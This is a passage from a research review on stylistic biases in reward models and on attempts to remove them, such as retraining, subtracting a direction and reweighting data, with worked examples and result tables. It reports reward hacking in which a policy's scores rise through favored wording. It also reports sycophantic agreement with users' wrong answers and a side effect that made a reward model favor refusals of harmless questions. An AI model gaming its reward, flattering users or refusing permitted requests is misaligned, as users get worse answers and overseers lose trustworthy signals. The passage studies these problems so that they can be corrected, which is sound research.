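*Just the Facts* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of facts with rhetoric. It had a chatbot discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Belief fell by 11.62 points when the chatbot offered relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, about as much as when it was also told to persuade. Belief fell by only 3.81 points when the chatbot tried to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument.

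Persuasion without facts had about a third of the effect, and some of that third may come from asking people the same question twice. The facts here supported the true claim, so the result doesn't show how well rhetoric can persuade people of a falsehood. The chatbot that wasn't told to persuade presumably kept its usual style, which may have helped its facts sound convincing.

The evidence on LLM judges is less consistent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models argue legal cases before other models, and found that giving the advocates the original legal arguments had a small and rarely significant effect on how persuasive they were. This effect suggests that substance matters to these judges, but the success of meaningless text in *Reasoning or Rambling?* suggests that LLM judges can also be persuaded without it.

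Most of the persuasion that researchers have measured in people seems to come from content. Facts moved opinions more than rhetorical strategies did, and selective or unsupported claims harmed shoppers while flowery wording didn't. Length is the main exception, because longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Form and content are harder to separate when people can't check the claims they're given. Someone who hears 25 unfamiliar claims in a conversation can't verify most of them, but can notice that there are many. Many specific claims may then persuade as a confident tone does, by suggesting that the speaker knows the subject. One reward model showed a similar weakness, giving higher scores to answers with invented details about events that never happened.

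These experiments mostly leave out the features that reward models favor most consistently, such as bold text and contrasts. Google DeepMind's moral-argument experiment showed that a policy can adopt a more decisive style without improving its judgment, but no readers took part. A direct test would train two copies of a model on rewards that differ only in their preference for such wording, then compare how many wrong answers people accept from each.

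## Attempts to remove the preferences

A clean test of whether favored wording misleads readers would need two reward models that differ in only one preference. Several teams have tried to remove a single preference from a reward model without changing anything else. Their results also suggest how reward models store such preferences.

### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on counterexamples. They searched the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. In each new pair, the original chosen answer is still labeled as better than the one with the added feature. They mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to keep the data varied.

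After retraining, the average gap between the reward models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from two features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
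| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Retraining halved the gap in skew rates but reduced disagreement on individual pairs by only about a sixth. It mostly made the reward models favor the features less often, and did less to teach them which answers the features suit.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the worse results for structure and flattery to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models favored structure about as often as people did and flattery less often, so there was no excess to remove. The new training pairs help explain the overcorrection, because the feature always appears in the losing answer. If people mildly prefer structure, the structured version of an answer should score slightly higher. Pairs in which structure always loses push its score below that of the other version, and nothing in them limits the shift.

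The smaller changes could also be noise. With 100 questions per feature, a miscalibration rate of 15% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The improvements for vagueness and jargon are too large to be noise.

### Subtracting a direction

Fein and colleagues left the network's weights unchanged and edited the list of numbers, h, from which a reward model calculates its score. To find the part of h that represents hedging, they averaged h over many hedged answers and over the direct versions of the same answers, then subtracted the second average from the first. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction p with length 1, called a difference-of-means probe. They then removed that direction from each new answer:

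new h = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets the strength of the correction, which is normally 1.

Suppose h has only two numbers and the score is the first. The table shows a correct and a wrong answer, each with and without a hedge.

| Answer | h before | Score before | h after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | (4, 3) | 4 | (4, 3) | 4 |
| Correct, hedged | (1, 7) | 1 | (4, 3) | 4 |
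| Wrong, direct | (2, 1.5) | 2 | (2, 1.5) | 2 |
| Wrong, hedged | (−1, 5.5) | −1 | (2, 1.5) | 2 |

The hedged answers differ from the direct ones by (−3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector p is (−0.6, 0.8). For the hedged correct answer, h is (1, 7), so p·h = −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 5. Subtracting 5p, which is (−3, 4), leaves (4, 3). The hedged correct answer scored below the direct wrong one before the correction, but both correct answers now score above both wrong ones.

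This works in the example because correct and wrong answers differ at right angles to p. If they differed along p, the subtraction would erase that difference too.

In the five real reward models, the correction reduced the penalty for hedging. Each model then tended to score the direct version higher when it had ranked the options correctly, and the hedged version higher when it hadn't. This suggests that much of the penalty lies along one direction.

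The same method also reduced length preferences, both in the older DeBERTa model, which favored long math solutions, and in the newer models, which penalized them. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.61 to 0.07, even though the probe came from school math. When reward models chose the best of 64 new math solutions, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

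For open-ended questions, the team built a new length probe from similar questions, so one direction may not represent length equally well for all types of questions. The team also found that reward models favor some options because of their position in a list. The correction reduced this preference in three of the five models.

These corrections had little effect on general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before any correction and after the one for hedging, and 69.3% after the one for length. The team's statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of 5 points or more.

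Subtracting a direction did not fix the reward models' preference for agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction also made them agree less with users who were right, or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares its direction with information the model needs. They consider the preference for text typical of certain language models just as hard to remove, because it is mixed with content and may vary from prompt to prompt.

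### Reweighting the training data

Retraining on rewrites and subtracting a direction both require researchers to name the unwanted feature. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues instead specified the result they wanted on RM-Bench. They aimed for a higher loss in the Easy setting, where style favors the right answer, and a lower loss in the Hard setting, where style favors the wrong one. They then worked out which of 74,508 Skywork pairs should count more in training and which should count less.

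To do this, they sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model with 9 billion parameters. If the copies that fit a training pair better also do better on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The researchers call the strength of this link the pair's susceptibility:

susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

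The team took the covariance across the altered copies. A negative susceptibility means more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The team calculated a new weight for every pair and trained a new reward model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The first reweighting used one target for each of the three settings, and the second used separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

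| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |
| Reweighted by length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

With three targets, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The reward model relied less on style but was no better at recognizing right answers. In the Normal setting, where both answers have the same style, it chose correctly about 70% of the time before and after. A model with that ability and no style preference would score about 70% in all three settings, so a successful repair would naturally lower Easy accuracy.

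Better data can improve all three RM-Bench scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 97.0 on Easy, 95.0 on Normal and 86.5 on Hard. But the same model penalized hedges heavily and favored triple spaces, so a good RM-Bench score doesn't rule out other preferences.

The length-only reweighting overcorrected, leaving the reward model better at Hard comparisons than at Easy ones. The reweighting was also extreme. If the chosen answer's extra length over the rejected one was one standard deviation above average, the pair got a weight of about −1.5, which reversed the rater's choice and counted it one and a half times. Wang and colleagues ran it only once and acknowledge that a gentler version might do better.

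### A side effect that the average concealed

The three-target reweighting made the reward model much worse on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In RM-Bench's Easy setting, its accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a rater had rejected a short refusal and chosen an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and their method had swapped the labels in 27% of them, teaching the reward model to favor the refusal in those cases. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the loss shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard comparisons remained.

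RewardBench 2 gave little sign of the problem. The average score was 1.4 points below the original both with the damage and after the fix. An unchanged score on a general benchmark, such as the one Bharadwaj and colleagues reported, is therefore weak evidence that a repair had no side effects.

The effect also varied by subject. Hard accuracy rose by 36.0 points on chat questions but only 0.3 on programming. The same weights also worked for other sizes of the model, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter version. With a Llama model, they raised it by only 2.8 points. The preference therefore seems to come partly from the training pairs and partly from how a particular family of models learns from them.

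Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on advanced graphics processors. SteerRM, a competing method, needs no retraining. It suppresses Markdown features inside the reward model, and Wang and colleagues cite results in which it raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points. Both methods used RM-Bench to make the repair as well as to test it, so the reported gains may overstate the improvement on other data.

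### Keeping surface statistics near human values

Developers can also correct the policy's reward without changing the preference model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue published stories. An LLM judge scored each continuation against a rubric of weighted criteria. The researchers had first tuned the prompt that generates these rubrics so that expert writing would outscore a model's. Without such tuning, LLM judges preferred model-written sections of research papers to the human originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases.

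Training raised the story model's rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human author scores 10. But the average sentence grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, far past the human average of 17.1. In a small follow-up, the team multiplied the reward by a measure of how closely the surface of the text matched the original:

final reward = rubric score × average of 12 feature scores

A feature scores 1 if its value is within one standard deviation of the human author's for the same passage. Beyond that, the score falls steadily until the difference reaches four standard deviations. A policy therefore loses reward for using too few semicolons as well as too many.

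| Feature | Human author | Before training | Rubric only | Rubric and surface score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Average of all 12 feature scores | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The text's surface became more human without lowering the rubric score, which stayed at 8.2. However, the average surface score was only slightly better than before training. The method also needs a human text for each prompt, and none of its 12 features measures contrasts or hedges.

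### Reducing contrasts in a finished model

Boggia tried to reduce contrasts such as "not X, but Y" without changing any reward. In Italian, a one-line instruction reduced them by half to nearly three-quarters. A small add-on network trained on example texts removed them almost entirely. Boggia could turn down the add-on's strength until the model used contrasts about as often as people do.

He argues that the target should be the human rate for each kind of writing. In his English counts, Claude used about twice as many contrasts as people did in speeches, so halving its rate there would bring it close to the human one. In informal answers it seemed to use far fewer than people did, so the same reduction would widen the gap. That underuse may be a counting error, but a single reduction for all writing would widen the gap wherever a model already underuses a form.

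Instructions and add-ons also leave the reward model's preference unchanged, so the contrasts could return if the developer later trains the chatbot with the same reward model.

### Telling the preference model what a user likes

Some preferences don't need removing if a preference model can follow the user's own. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented users with stated values and tastes in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. It had four LLM judges and two Skywork reward models predict which of two answers each user would prefer.

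Without any information about the user, accuracy was 42%, and the models favored long, confident answers. With the user's full profile, the best model reached about 75%. When the profile contained only the preferences that mattered for the question, accuracy was above 99%. The full profile had roughly 200 statements about values and four about style, so the main difficulty seems to be finding the relevant ones.

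The 99% figure partly results from the study's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly under that condition. When a user's values and style preferences favored different answers, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style preferences.

A style profile can show a preference model what a user likes, such as brief answers, but not whether an answer is correct. If the user likes confident wording, a model that follows the profile will favor that wording in wrong answers too.

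### Overcorrection

Repairs tend to overshoot when they penalize a feature without setting a target level for it. The retraining pairs always penalized structure and the length-only weights always penalized length, so a reward model can move from one bias to the opposite one, as newer reward models seem to have done with length.

Subtracting a direction can also overshoot. In the two-number example, setting α to 1.5 would turn the hedged correct answer into (5.5, 1). Its score would be 5.5, above the direct version's 4, so the model would now favor hedges.

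Fein and colleagues saw a related problem when they tried to improve how reward models respond to labels such as "confidence: high". The table shows the correlation between the label a model favored and whether it had ranked the answer correctly, where higher is better.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
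| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full strength was best for the Qwen model but harmful for both Llama models, whose preference for certain labels contained useful information. Developers therefore have to choose the strength separately for each reward model.

### Substitution

A repair can also remove one form of a habit without removing its cause. For example, a policy penalized for dashes might make the same contrasts with "rather than". Counting dashes would then make the repair look completely successful.

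Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to write sections of research papers. After the first round, its score on the training rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0. They created a second set of rubrics to find its remaining faults. The trained model scored 7.0 on this set, while the original model scored 10.4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model because the second set targeted its weaknesses. Still, the score on the first set alone would have suggested that the writing was now better than the human original.

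A second round of training with both sets restored the score on the second set to 10.4. In a small blind comparison, the researchers preferred the final model's sections to the original model's 16 times out of 18. Training against several measures in turn can help, but each new round may create faults that the existing measures don't detect.

### How to audit a repair

A developer who wants to remove a preference could check the result in five steps:

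1. Before changing anything, collect human choices between counterfactual pairs for each kind of prompt. Use questions with known answers for confidence and flattery, because raters may share those biases. Estimating a miscalibration rate of 15% with a standard error of 1 point takes about 1,300 pairs.
2. Set the target from those results, and try several strengths of the repair. For a matter of taste, the target is the rate at which people choose the feature.
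3. Test the repaired model on new pairs, and report the miscalibration rate as well as the skew rate. Report each kind of prompt separately, since an average can hide a collapse in one of them.
4. Measure related features that the repair didn't target. After a repair for "not X, but Y", for example, test "rather than" and "instead of". Then run another open-ended search for new preferences.
5. Train a policy on the original reward model and another on the repaired one, and compare their answers. Best-of-n sampling is a cheaper first check, but it can't reveal habits that appear only after training.

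Bharadwaj et al. and Wang et al. tested only the reward models, while Fein et al. also tested best-of-n sampling. The repairs changed which answers scored higher, but none of the three groups tested whether a chatbot trained on the repaired scores would write differently.
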